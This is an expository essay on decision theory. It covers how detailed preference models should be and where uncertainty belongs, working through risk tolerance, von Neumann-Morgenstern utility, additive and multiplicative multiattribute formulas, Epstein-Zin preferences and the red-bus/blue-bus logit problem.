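# How Detailed a Preference Model Should Be, and Where Uncertainty Belongs in a Decision Model

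## The parts of a decision model

A decision model is a formal description of a choice. Economists use decision models to predict behaviour, decision analysts use them to give advice, and philosophers study them to learn what makes a choice rational. Nearly all decision models share a few parts. The decision maker has *options*, the things she can do. The world may be in any of several *states*, which she does not control and may be unsure about. Each option and state together yield an *outcome*, which is what she ends up with once no uncertainty in the model remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with a stroll on a day when it may rain. The stroll is comfortable in either state if she takes an umbrella. If she doesn't, it is very comfortable when the day stays dry, and wet and miserable when it rains.

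Once the modeller gives each state a probability, an option amounts to a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If the chance of rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.3 chance of misery. (The vocabulary varies. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, uses "prospect" for an outcome, while many philosophers use the same word for an option.)

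The model has two parts. The *outcome model* computes the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities, using forecasts, engineering estimates and market research. The *preference model* ranks the outcomes, or the lotteries over them, by how much the decision maker wants them. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory of choice under uncertainty is still the best known, made a similar distinction between people's desires about outcomes and their beliefs about states.

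This division raises two questions. The first is how much structure the preference model should have. A modeller can write a precise formula for how much the decision maker wants each outcome, or use only a ranking, which may leave some pairs of outcomes uncompared. The second is where uncertainty belongs. Someone hesitating over a job offer may be unsure what the job will be like or how much she will come to care about the salary. It is unclear whether a modeller should treat these two kinds of doubt alike, or whether an observer could tell them apart.

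### Two machines

Suppose a firm must buy one of two machines. Machine A earns 100 for certain (in thousands of dollars). Machine B earns 180 if demand holds up, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise earns 0. Its mean earnings are 0.6 × 180 = 108. These earnings and probabilities are the whole outcome model, which every firm in the example accepts unless otherwise stated.

A *risk-neutral* firm ranks lotteries by their means. Since 108 is more than 100, it buys B.

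A second firm dislikes risk. Its preference model uses *exponential utility*, which assigns each level of earnings x the number u(x) = −exp(−x/ρ) and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, calls ρ the firm's risk tolerance; its reciprocal, 1/ρ, is the firm's risk aversion. This firm's risk aversion is 0.01, so ρ is 100. That means the firm is roughly indifferent between refusing and accepting a coin toss that wins it 100 or loses it 50, an interpretation Smith credits to the decision analyst Ronald Howard.

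The firm's average utility for machine B is 0.6 × (−exp(−1.8)) + 0.4 × (−1), or about −0.499. A guaranteed sum of −100 × ln(0.499), or about 69.5, has the same utility. Economists call this sum the *certainty equivalent* of the lottery. Machine A's certainty equivalent is 100, so the firm buys A.

The gap between B's mean and its certainty equivalent, 108 − 69.5 = 38.5, is the *risk premium*, the amount of average earnings the firm would give up to remove the risk. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) relates this premium to the measure of risk aversion. For small gambles, the premium is close to the variance divided by 2ρ. Machine B is not a small gamble for a firm with a tolerance of 100, but the approximation is still close: its variance of 7,776 gives a premium of 38.9.

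Both firms prefer 180 to 100 and 100 to 0, and they agree on every outcome and probability, but they buy different machines. The preference model therefore needs more than a ranking of outcomes to determine the choice, though how much more is less obvious. With the exponential formula, the choice changes at a risk tolerance of about 495, so a firm only needs to know whether its risk tolerance is above or below that figure to pick its machine.

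The example also shows how uncertainty can make a choice hard to interpret. A third firm might be risk-neutral like the first but put the probability of strong demand at 0.5. It would value B at 90 and buy A. An observer who sees only the purchase cannot tell this firm from the cautious one, even though the third firm differs from the risk-neutral buyer of B in its outcome model and the cautious firm differs from that buyer in its preference model.

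### Rankings, value functions and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers one thing to another. A *ranking* collects such comparisons, and in the standard case it is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two items, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, she also ranks X at least as high as Z.

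A *value function* represents a ranking of outcomes by giving better outcomes higher numbers. It adds little when outcomes differ only in money, but it becomes useful when they differ in several respects, or *attributes*. Abbas gives the example of a job with a salary and a number of vacation days. Anyone who wants more of both will prefer a salary of 4 with vacation of 6 to a salary of 2 with the same vacation. Comparing (4, 6) with (6, 5) is harder because it requires a trade-off between the two attributes, which a value function records. When nothing is uncertain, each option leads to a single outcome, and the best option is the one whose outcome has the highest number.

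Only the order of these numbers matters. Any increasing transformation, such as squaring positive values, gives another value function that works equally well. For the machines, the values 2, 1 and 0 rank earnings of 180, 100 and 0 correctly, and so do 10, 9 and 0. Such a scale is called *ordinal*.

So averaging the values of a value function is a mistake unless something beyond the ranking fixes the numbers. On the scale 2, 1, 0, machine B averages 1.2 and machine A gets 1. On the scale 10, 9, 0, machine B averages 6 and machine A gets 9. Changing the scale reverses the choice, even though the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

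In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Someone who picks tea over coffee shows that she prefers tea, but no choice of that kind could show by how much. If these economists were right, maximising average utility would make no sense. The textbook chapter *Preference* describes how Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, answered the objection by considering choices between lotteries as well as choices between sure things.

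For the machines, their method assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, 180, and a utility of 0 to the worst, 0. An analyst then asks the firm for the probability p at which it would be indifferent between 100 for certain and a lottery that yields 180 with probability p and 0 otherwise. That p is the utility of 100. It is 100/180, or about 0.556, for the risk-neutral firm and about 0.757 for the cautious firm, using the exponential formula.

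| | Utility of 180 | Utility of 100 | Utility of 0 | Expected utility of B | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral firm | 1 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| Cautious firm (ρ = 100) | 1 | 0.757 | 0 | 0.6 | A |

The table also shows why an expected value is the right thing to compute. For the cautious firm, machine A is worth as much as a 0.757 chance of 180, and machine B is a 0.6 chance of 180. When two lotteries have the same pair of prizes, anyone should take the one with the better chance of the better prize. Abbas shows that the same reduction works for any number of outcomes. Replacing each outcome with its matching lottery between the best and the worst, then multiplying the probabilities through, reduces every option to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which is the option's expected utility.

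A *utility function* in this sense, often called a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, is a set of numbers whose expected value ranks lotteries. It can be changed in far fewer ways than a value function can, because the only changes allowed are multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding a constant to them all. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different sizes of degree, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both. Scales of this kind are called *cardinal* or, more exactly, interval scales. The functions −exp(−x/100) and 1 − exp(−x/100) differ only by a constant, so they are the same utility function. Earnings x and −exp(−x/100) are interchangeable as value functions, since both increase with earnings, but as utility functions they lead to different choices of machine.

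In the modern theory, preferences come first and utilities are numbers that represent them. The word "utility" can mislead because in older economics it meant a quantity of pleasure, which explained why people preferred one thing to another. A utility of 0.757 marks the point where a firm is indifferent between a sure thing and a gamble. It does not measure anyone's satisfaction, and one firm's 0.757 cannot be compared with another's 0.556 as an amount of anything.

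Some choices under uncertainty need no utility function. If machine C earned at least 190 whatever happened, its worst outcome would beat B's best, and a ranking of outcomes would be enough to choose C. A ranking would also be enough if machine D earned 180 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. Every firm that prefers more money to less should take D over B, because D has at least as good a chance of exceeding any given sum, and a better chance for some sums. A and B are hard to compare because neither has this kind of advantage.

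### What the axioms require

The method of matching lotteries assumes that the decision maker's preferences hang together well enough for it to work. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly what "well enough" means. Stated informally, their conditions are these:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: her preferences do not run in circles.
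- *Continuity*: if she prefers 180 to 100 and 100 to 0, some chance of 180, with 0 as the alternative, is just as good to her as 100 for certain.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and some third machine to a coin toss between B and that same third machine.
- *Reduction*: she cares about the final probabilities of the outcomes and not about how many stages the lottery takes to deliver them. (Some presentations treat this as a technical assumption and list only four axioms.)

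The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries as she does. This function is unique up to rescaling and shifting.

Each condition has its critics. Completeness is doubtful when people compare very different things; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks whether anyone must be able to rank making two more people literate against having two more people live to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left her where she started. Many people object to continuity because they think no odds would induce them to risk death for $10. The reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence has faced the strongest challenge, since Maurice Allais constructed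 pairs of lotteries in the early 1950s over which many people violate it and see nothing wrong with doing so.

The axioms don't determine the shape of the utility function. They require the firm to have some number for the utility of 100, but any number between 0 and 1 will do if more money is better. Abbas notes that the rules of expected utility put no major restriction on the type of formula, apart from giving better outcomes higher numbers and matching the decision maker's own indifferences. The exponential formula and the weighted sum of attributes are additions to the theory. A firm could satisfy every axiom and still have preferences that no textbook formula fits.

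Analysts add formulas because asking about every outcome is slow. With three outcomes, the firm has only one question to answer, but with thousands of combinations of profit, injuries and delay, it would have far too many. Analysts can shorten the list by leaving out attributes that matter only through their effect on others. They can shorten it much further by assuming that preferences over one attribute do not depend on the levels of the rest (utility independence is the standard version for lotteries). Such independence assumptions are substantive claims about what the decision maker wants, and she may never have agreed to them.

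### Three jobs for a preference model

Whether a formula's assumptions are acceptable depends partly on the model's purpose, which may be to predict what people will choose, to recommend what they should choose, or to state what they value. The book chapter *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (2011) makes a related distinction between how people decide, how "rational" people should decide, and how to help ordinary people who aspire to be rational decide better. These lines of work have diverged. According to the abstract of *What Common Ground Exists for Descriptive, Prescriptive, and Normative Utility Theories?*, psychologists built models to accommodate violations of independence and transitivity, while decision analysts continued to defend expected utility as a practical tool.

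Corporate risk tolerance, the ρ of the machine example, can take very different values depending on which of the jobs is being done. Smith collects several answers to how large it should be. Howard interviewed top executives and typically found a tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of the firm's equity. By that rule, the cautious firm above has equity of about 600, and a firm with more than about 3,000 would buy machine B. Walls and Dyer instead estimated tolerances from the investments that oil and gas companies had made, and found much smaller figures. Finance theorists commonly say that a firm should be neutral towards risks unconnected with the wider economy.

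Smith starts from the shareholders. An owner with a share s of the firm bears only that share of any gamble, so if her own risk tolerance is r, she would like the firm to act with a tolerance of r/s. Someone with a personal tolerance of 20 who holds a thousandth of the firm wants it to act with a tolerance of 20,000, which makes machine B clearly worth buying. Smith concludes that large companies with reasonably diversified shareholders should tolerate far more risk than decision analysts have typically suggested.

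A low ρ could therefore correctly predict that managers will turn down machine B, yet be the wrong value to use when advising them on their shareholders' behalf. The amount of detail needed also depends on the model's purpose. To recommend a machine, an analyst who accepts the exponential form needs to know only whether the firm's risk tolerance is above or below 495. To predict a long series of purchases at different odds, she would want the exact value of ρ, and perhaps a different formula if the exponential did not fit the firm's choices. Stating what the owners value requires more care, because a precise utility for 100 commits them to a view about every gamble between 0 and 180, including gambles they have never considered. If they have decided only that more money is better, a simple ranking may describe their values more accurately, even though it leaves the choice between A and B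 open.

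## What additive and multiplicative utility functions assume

Ten attributes with five levels each give 9,765,625 possible outcomes, and assessing them one by one would take 9,765,623 questions. Analysts instead assess a utility function for each attribute and combine these functions with a formula.

*Preference Modeling of Utility Surfaces* (Nahas, 1977) traces this approach to a 1965 article in which Peter Fishburn gave axioms for an additive formula. Pollak's multiplicative formula came later. The standard reference for both is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

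### The two formulas

Each attribute i has its own utility function uᵢ, which runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. It also has a weight kᵢ, which is the utility of an outcome that is best on attribute i and worst on everything else. The additive form is a weighted sum:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The multiplicative form has one more constant, K:

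1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

The analyst doesn't ask about K directly. The best possible outcome has a utility of 1, so 1 + K must equal (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ), and this equation determines K once the weights are known. If the weights happen to add up to 1, K is 0 and the additive form returns as a special case. With only two attributes the multiplicative form is easier to read:

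U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Additive and multiplicative utility functions greatly reduce the number of questions an analyst must ask. For ten attributes at five levels each, the analyst asks 30 questions to find three intermediate utilities per attribute, plus nine for the weights in the additive form or ten in the multiplicative form.

### A test with two coin tosses

Suppose a firm cares about profit and injuries. An analyst fixes injuries at zero and asks the firm what chance of earning 180, with 0 as the alternative, would be as good as earning 100 for certain. She then asks again with injuries fixed at ten. Profit is *utility independent* of injuries if the firm's answer to every such question about profit is the same whatever the fixed number of injuries.

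With two attributes, the multiplicative form requires each to be utility independent of the other. With three or more, the condition also applies to groups of attributes. For example, preferences over lotteries on profit and delay together must not depend on injuries. If only the single attributes are utility independent, Abbas shows that a longer "multilinear" formula still holds. It has a separate constant for each combination of attributes, or 1,022 constants for ten attributes.

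The additive form needs a stronger condition. Consider two coin tosses:

- *Matched toss*: heads brings a profit of 180 and no injuries, tails a profit of 0 and ten injuries.
- *Mixed toss*: heads brings a profit of 180 and ten injuries, tails a profit of 0 and no injuries.

Both tosses give the firm an even chance of the high profit and an even chance of ten injuries, and they differ only in whether the good results occur together. Under the additive form, the matched toss has an expected utility of ½(k₁ + k₂) + ½(0), and the mixed toss has ½k₁ + ½k₂. These are equal for any weights, so a firm with an additive utility function must be indifferent between the tosses. The general condition, *additive independence*, is that two lotteries are equally good if they have the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately.

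Many sensible firms would not be indifferent between the two tosses. A firm that could survive a bad year for profit or a bad year for injuries, but not both at once, would choose the mixed toss, but one that placed little value on a profit accompanied by ten injuries would choose the matched toss. The multiplicative form can represent either preference.

| Weights on profit and injuries | K | Expected utility of matched toss | Expected utility of mixed toss |
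|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 4.44 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Someone who prefers the mixed toss treats the two attributes as *substitutes*, because a good level of one makes up for a bad level of the other, and K is negative. Someone who prefers the matched toss treats them as *complements*, and K is positive.

### One constant for every pair

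With more than two attributes, the single constant K becomes a restriction. Multiplying out the formula for three attributes gives:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + K(k₁k₂u₁u₂ + k₁k₃u₁u₃ + k₂k₃u₂u₃) + K²k₁k₂k₃u₁u₂u₃

If the third attribute is fixed, the strength of the interaction between the first two is Kk₁k₂(1 + Kk₃u₃). The term in brackets is always positive because K is greater than −1 and neither k₃ nor u₃ can exceed 1. K alone therefore determines the sign of the interaction, and the same is true of the other two pairs, so the pairs are either all complementary or all substitutable.

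Some ordinary preferences don't fit any value of K, because they treat some pairs of attributes as substitutes and others as complements. Someone choosing a holiday may care about its length, the weather and whether the hotel has an indoor pool. Weather and pool are substitutes, because the pool matters most when it rains. Length and weather are complements if an extra week is a pleasure in the sun and a burden in the rain.

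Nahas objected to this kind of symmetry in 1977. He complained that researchers chose formulas for their simplicity and so imposed the same regularities on every attribute. He proposed assuming only the regularities that a particular decision maker's preferences show, and asking directly about the parts of those preferences that don't break down into single attributes. This takes more questions, and he left the analyst to decide how much accuracy was worth the effort.

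### What engineers have done with the formulas

Abbas and Cadenbach (2018), in *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design*, reviewed how engineers apply utility theory to design and found four recurring mistakes. One is to assign utility to things that matter only as a means. A company may care about market share, brand recognition and product quality because they affect profit. Abbas and Cadenbach suggest asking whether the company would accept a lower profit in exchange for a better score on one of them. If it wouldn't, that factor is an *indirect* attribute, which belongs in the outcome model with the probabilities. Some analyses make the larger mistake of maximising the customer's utility when the company is making the decision.

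Another mistake is to treat costs from different sources as different attributes. Some studies of how to choose a robot score load capacity and work speed separately without working out what either costs, so they risk valuing a dollar lost to slow work differently from a dollar lost to small loads. Engineers also put probabilities into the utility function, often without noticing. For example, reliability is a probability when it means the chance of a breakdown. Abbas and Cadenbach would have the modeller ask why breakdowns matter, put the chance of a breakdown into the outcome model, and count the repair bills and lost sales as money.

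The fourth mistake is to use only the additive and multiplicative forms, as if utility theory included no others. Abbas and Cadenbach cite eight design papers that use a weighted sum and ten that use the multiplicative form. They report that engineers seldom notice the restrictions these forms impose, and that those who do tend to wrongly blame utility theory for them.

The eighteen papers are examples. Abbas and Cadenbach don't say how they searched or how many papers used some other form, and they don't test whether the independence conditions fail in the cases they cite. Their review shows that the two formulas are popular, but their case that the formulas do harm depends on an example about a milling tool.

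### The milling tool

A company makes parts by high-speed machining, using a costly tool that wears out. The quantities that matter are the time t it takes to make a part, the cost c of the tool, and the tool's life l. Time costs money at a constant rate. The machine is cutting for 45% of the time it takes to make a part, and only cutting wears the tool, so a part that takes t hours uses up 0.45t/l of a tool. An extra hour therefore costs more when the tool is more expensive or wears out faster.

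The company has exponential utility over money with a risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar. To test utility independence, an analyst holds the cost and life of the tool fixed and offers a choice between a known manufacturing time and a lottery over two other times. The company is indifferent when the probability in the lottery is 0.945.

If time is utility independent of the other two quantities, the company must be indifferent between the options at a probability of 0.945 for any tool. Abbas and Cadenbach keep the probability at 0.945, change the tool, and calculate what each option is worth to the company. With a tool life of 1.5 hours, the two options are worth $615 and $515. With a tool cost of $300, they are worth $678 and $619. A company that asserts utility independence must be indifferent in both cases, even though it values one option $100 more than the other in the first case and $59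 more in the second.

Suppose a part sells for $1,000 and each hour of production costs $100. The company can choose either a certain production time of two hours, worth $800, or a lottery between one hour, worth $900, and four hours, worth $600. With a risk aversion of 0.01, it is indifferent when the chance of one hour is 0.91. Now suppose a tool that wears out faster raises the cost of an hour to $200. The certain option is then worth $600, and the lottery is between $800 and $200. If the chance of one hour is still 0.91, the lottery's certainty equivalent is only about $438. The company would need a 0.984 chance of one hour to be indifferent.

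The probability changes because the gap between the lottery's two prizes has doubled from $300 to $600, and a risk-averse company's dislike of a gap grows faster than the gap itself. A risk-neutral company would answer two-thirds with either tool, and Abbas and Cadenbach accept that such a company would pass the test. They also give a shortcut for anyone who knows the value function, which is to calculate the risk aversion towards one attribute and check whether any other attribute appears in the result. Here the risk aversion towards time is 0.01 times the cost of an hour, and that cost depends on the tool.

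The logic is sound, but the error is large because the example assumes extreme risk aversion. A risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar means a risk tolerance of $100, which by Howard's rule of thumb would suit a company with only $600 in equity. If the company in the rounder example had a tolerance of $100,000, wrongly assuming utility independence would misprice the lottery by about 20 cents. But if one uncertain time applied to a thousand parts, the stakes would also be a thousand times larger, and the error would be as large relative to them as it was with the $100 tolerance. Utility independence is therefore a harmless approximation only when the gamble is small compared with the company's risk tolerance.

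### Preferences or physics

The formulas reduce the number of questions an analyst has to ask, and she can test their conditions before relying on them. She can ask the same lottery question with the other attributes at different levels, and if the answers differ, she can drop the formula. In the rounder example, answers of 0.91 and 0.984 would have been enough warning. But the test depends on careful answers. Someone who thinks only about hours, and forgets what an hour costs with each tool, may well say 0.91 both times.

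Thurston (2001), in *Real and misconceived limitations to decision based design with utility analysis*, lists the independence conditions among the most commonly misunderstood parts of utility analysis. Abbas and Cadenbach quote her as writing that the conditions have "nothing to do with the physical design artifact" and concern preferences for attributes. On this view, an engineer can't reject utility independence just because two attributes are physically linked. Stronger ladders are usually heavier, for example, but a buyer's attitude to gambles on strength may not depend on weight.

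Abbas and Cadenbach reply that ignoring the physical links produces inconsistent trade-offs. Their simplest example is a company that earns money from electrical power, which equals the current squared multiplied by the resistance. An analyst assesses one exponential utility function for current and another for resistance, and multiplies them. Two amps through two ohms give eight watts, and so does one amp through eight ohms, so the company should value the two equally. But if the two functions have the same risk aversion, their product depends on current plus resistance. That sum is 4 for the first combination and 9 for the second, so the formula ranks the second well above the first.

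Thurston is right that the conditions describe preferences. A physical link between two attributes affects only which combinations are possible, and that belongs in the outcome model. Abbas and Cadenbach are right that when attributes matter only because they produce money, physics and prices determine the preferences over them. But all their examples are of this kind. Current, resistance, tool cost and tool life are indirect attributes, and by Abbas and Cadenbach's own first rule, none of them should appear in a utility function. They would have the company assess a single utility function over money and calculate the rest. So the examples don't count against using the multiplicative form for, say, profit and injuries, if the company cares about each for its own sake.

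Utility independence can still fail for attributes like those, even with no physics involved, because of how a person values them together. Abbas adapts an example from Howard in which someone facing a medical decision values a life at consumption multiplied by a power of health. If she has exponential utility over that value, her aversion to gambles on consumption is proportional to the same power of health, so it falls as her health gets worse.

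### When nothing is uncertain

Analysts also use the additive formula as a value function, which requires weaker assumptions than using it as a utility function. The condition is *preferential independence*, which means that trade-offs among some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, give the standard result that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest.

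An additive utility function can favour an unusable design. Hazelrigg (2014), in *Not So Subtle Subtleties Regarding Preferences*, compares two aeroplanes on ten equally weighted attributes. Design A scores 7 out of 10 on every attribute. Design B scores 10 on nine attributes and 0 on safety, because it crashes almost every time it flies. No one would fly B, but adding the scores ranks it above A, by 90 points to 70.

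Giving safety more than 30% of the weight would put A ahead, so this particular result depends on the weights. A more fundamental problem is that speed is valuable only in a plane that doesn't crash. This violates preferential independence, and no set of weights can express it. Multiplying the scores would give every unsafe plane a total of 0, but it would also give 0 to a safe plane that scored 0 for maintainability. Engineers often set a minimum level of safety instead. Hazelrigg dislikes this because the minimum, rather than the preference, then determines the design.

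He concludes that preference models are the opposite of physical ones, which usually become more accurate with more detail. He argues that in a preference model, details such as an additive form are constraints that get in the way, and that the best model is simply that more money is better than less. He is right that the additive form is a constraint, but calling it detail is misleading, because it constrains the model by leaving detail out. A weighted sum over ten attributes takes 39 answers. Assessing every outcome separately would take almost ten million, and the resulting utility function would be far more detailed but impose nothing beyond the axioms.

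In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) claims instead that a weighted sum is the only admissible way to combine preferences. He starts from the premise that only differences between preference scores have meaning. He rescales the scores on each criterion by their mean and standard deviation across the available options, then takes the weighted average. But one of his axioms is that, once the criteria share a zero point, adding is valid and non-linear methods are not. He therefore assumes the point that someone with Hazelrigg's aeroplane in mind would dispute.

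The rescaling also makes the ranking depend on which options are on the list. In Wolfert's example of four designs, the third ranks just above the fourth. Adding a fifth design that scores 50 for functionality, 50 for footprint and 0 for cost changes the standard deviations enough to put the fourth above the third. Yet the fifth design is worse than the fourth on two criteria and no better on the others, so nobody would choose it.

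### Strength of preference

Additive value functions involve another assumption, which many analysts make without noticing. Smith and Dyer came across it while reviewing applications of decision analysis, including a 1998 study for the US Air Force in which Parnell and colleagues scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes. The study's teams agreed on the shape of a curve for each attribute, and the analysts then added up the weighted results. Smith thought that preferential independence was enough to justify this. Dyer replied that preferential independence guarantees an additive function exists, but doesn't justify finding it this way.

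Analysts usually draw such a curve by asking for midpoints, such as the level of an attribute that gives half the improvement of going from worst to best. Most people answer by comparing how much better each step feels, so their answers depend on strength of preference as well as ranking. A value function that correctly represents both the ranking and these comparisons is called a *measurable value function*.

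Smith and Dyer show what can go wrong, using the example of a person who values a life at q × √l × u(c), where q is quality of life on a scale up to 1, l is its length in years, and u(c) depends on consumption. Her preferences satisfy preferential independence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking, so a correct additive value function exists. If she were asked for the midpoint between qualities of 0.2 and 1, she would naturally say 0.60, but the midpoint for the correct additive function is 0.447.

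The correct question involves a trade-off with another attribute. Starting from 50 years, at what quality level would she give up as many years to reach that level from 0.2 as to move from that level to 1? The answer is 0.447. She would give up 40 years to move from 0.2 to 0.447, because 0.2 × √50 equals 0.447 × √10, and the same number to move from 0.447 to 1. Few people could work this out, and Smith and Dyer know of only one application that used the method.

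The easy answers can lead to a wrong ranking. Suppose length of life runs from 0 to 50 years and consumption is fixed. She would rather have 50 years at a quality of 0.2 than no years at a quality of 1, so length gets more weight than quality. An additive function built from her natural midpoints then ranks 50 years at 0.2 above 12.5 years at 0.6. Her own formula reverses that ranking, giving 1.41 times u(c) for the longer life and 2.12 times u(c) for the shorter one.

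The natural midpoints would have been correct if her preferences satisfied *difference independence*, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. They don't, because better health is worth more to her in a longer life. Some theorists doubt that comparing improvements means anything, since no choice reveals how they compare. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if he were asked to make such a comparison, he would ask what the question meant.

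Smith hoped to avoid the difficulty by measuring value in money. Suppose a doctor would be equally happy with a salary of $100,000 in Los Angeles or $120,000 in Ann Arbor, in jobs of equal prestige. Living in Los Angeles is then worth $20,000 to her, and an analyst can add such sums to her salary without mentioning strength of preference. But the analyst has to assume that the sum would be the same at any salary, which Dyer pointed out is difference independence again. This assumption also makes value linear in money, although a doctor might well pay more to live in San Francisco once she earned more. Smith accepted the point, and the two now advise analysts to check difference independence as well as preferential independence before using an additive function.

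## Side effects of common formulas for risk, time and random choice

Additive and multiplicative functions combine attributes, but economists who study saving, share prices or travel also need formulas for consumption at different dates and for people whose choices vary from day to day. These formulas impose assumptions that their users never intended. Economists have usually responded by adding parameters, which sometimes only moves a constraint to another part of the formula instead of removing it.

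### One number for risk and time

The exponential function in the machine example keeps a firm's risk tolerance constant in dollars. For households, economists more often assume *constant relative risk aversion*, which means a person's attitude to a gamble on a given percentage of consumption is the same at every level of consumption. The formula is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln(c) when γ is 1, where γ is the person's relative risk aversion. To value a whole life, economists add up the utility of each year's consumption, usually with less weight on later years.

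This sum uses the same curve for risk and for changes over time. Suppose γ is 10. An even chance of consuming 110 or 90 this year is then worth about 95.6 for certain. Now suppose the person instead consumes 110 this year and 90 next year, with no uncertainty. If she weights the years equally, the formula adds the same two utilities, so it implies that she would be just as happy with 95.6 in both years. She would give up 4.4% of her consumption to avoid a fall she could fully predict.

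The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* (EIS) measures how readily someone shifts consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. Under this formula, the EIS is always 1/γ, so a risk aversion of 10 forces an EIS of 0.1. If such a person expected her consumption to grow by 2% a year, she would want to borrow at any interest rate below about 22%, even though disliking gambles doesn't imply being so willing to borrow.

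Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin separated the two attitudes in 1989. In their formula, the person first replaces her uncertain future with its certainty equivalent, using one parameter, and then combines that with this year's consumption, using another:

Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β[E(Uₜ₊₁^α)]^(ρ/α)

Here β is the weight on the future, relative risk aversion is 1 − α, and the EIS is 1/(1 − ρ). When α equals ρ, this formula reduces to the older one.

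The order of the two steps has a side effect: the value of a gamble depends on when it is resolved. Suppose someone will consume 100 in year one and either 200 or 50 in year two, depending on a fair coin toss. Her risk aversion is 3, her EIS is 1 and she weights the years equally, so she values a known pair of amounts at their geometric mean. If the toss comes after year one, she first reduces the 200 or 50 to a certainty equivalent of 68.6, then combines it with 100 to get 82.8. If the toss comes before year one, she faces an even chance of two known pairs, 100 then 200 (worth 141.4) or 100 then 50 (worth 70.7), and she values that gamble at 89.4.

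She would therefore give up 7.4% of her consumption to have the toss early, even though she consumes 100 in year one regardless and so cannot use the news. With an early toss, the formula combines the safe year with each result before applying her risk aversion, which narrows the gap between the results. In general, someone with Epstein-Zin preferences wants early news if her risk aversion is greater than 1/EIS, and late news if it is smaller. She is indifferent only if the two are equal, and the formula was designed to let them differ.

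Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, calculated how strong this taste is in well-known models of share prices. They measured it by the fraction of her present and future consumption that a model's representative person would give up to learn at the next date how all the risk turns out.

| Risk to consumption | Risk aversion | EIS | Consumption given up for early news |
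|---|---|---|---|
| Growth shocks that don't persist | 10 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Growth shocks that don't persist | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Growth shocks that persist | 10 | 1.5 | 29% |
| The same, with changing volatility | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters with a persistently varying probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The rows with persistent growth shocks come from Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's "long-run risks" model, which explains several puzzles about share prices. In the version with changing volatility, the person would give up 57% of her consumption to remove the risk entirely, and 31% just to learn the outcome sooner.

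Epstein and colleagues find these figures implausible, but they admit that they are judging from introspection. They know of no market or experimental evidence on how much people would pay. In field studies, many people decline to learn the results of medical tests, which suggests that some would rather not know, but it is hard to extrapolate from health to consumption. Defenders of the models can't easily argue that early news helps people plan, because the question concerns consumption that the news won't change. They can't appeal to anxiety about waiting either, because it would make a person more willing to bear a given gamble as its resolution approached, and Epstein-Zin preferences rule out that kind of inconsistency.

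The added parameter lets risk aversion and the EIS vary separately, but those two settings then determine the taste for early news. An analyst could shrink that taste by setting the EIS close to 1/γ, but with high risk aversion Bansal and Yaron's model would then produce the wrong interest rates. More elaborate risk preferences can make the taste stronger. When Epstein and colleagues let the person put extra weight on disappointing results, one way of matching the two models raised a premium from about 1% to about 23%.

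### Red buses and blue buses

Anyone who estimates preferences from choices has to explain why similar people in similar situations choose differently. A *random utility model* does this by adding an error to the utility of each option, to stand for everything the analyst can't observe. The most common version, *logit*, assumes that the errors are independent of one another and all follow the same bell-shaped but slightly lopsided distribution. If V is the part of an option's utility that the analyst can observe, the probability of choosing option i is then

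Pᵢ = e^Vᵢ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + … + e^Vₙ)

Bierlaire works through the standard problem case in *Nested logit models*. Commuters can travel by car or by bus, and both take time T. If the analyst observes only travel time, both options have V = βT, and the probability of taking the car is e^βT / (e^βT + e^βT) = 1/2. Suppose some of the buses are red and the rest are blue, and the analyst lists them as separate options. The denominator gains a third identical term, and each probability becomes 1/3. The predicted share of commuters who drive falls from a half to a third only because the buses were split by colour. If nobody cares about colour, half should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus.

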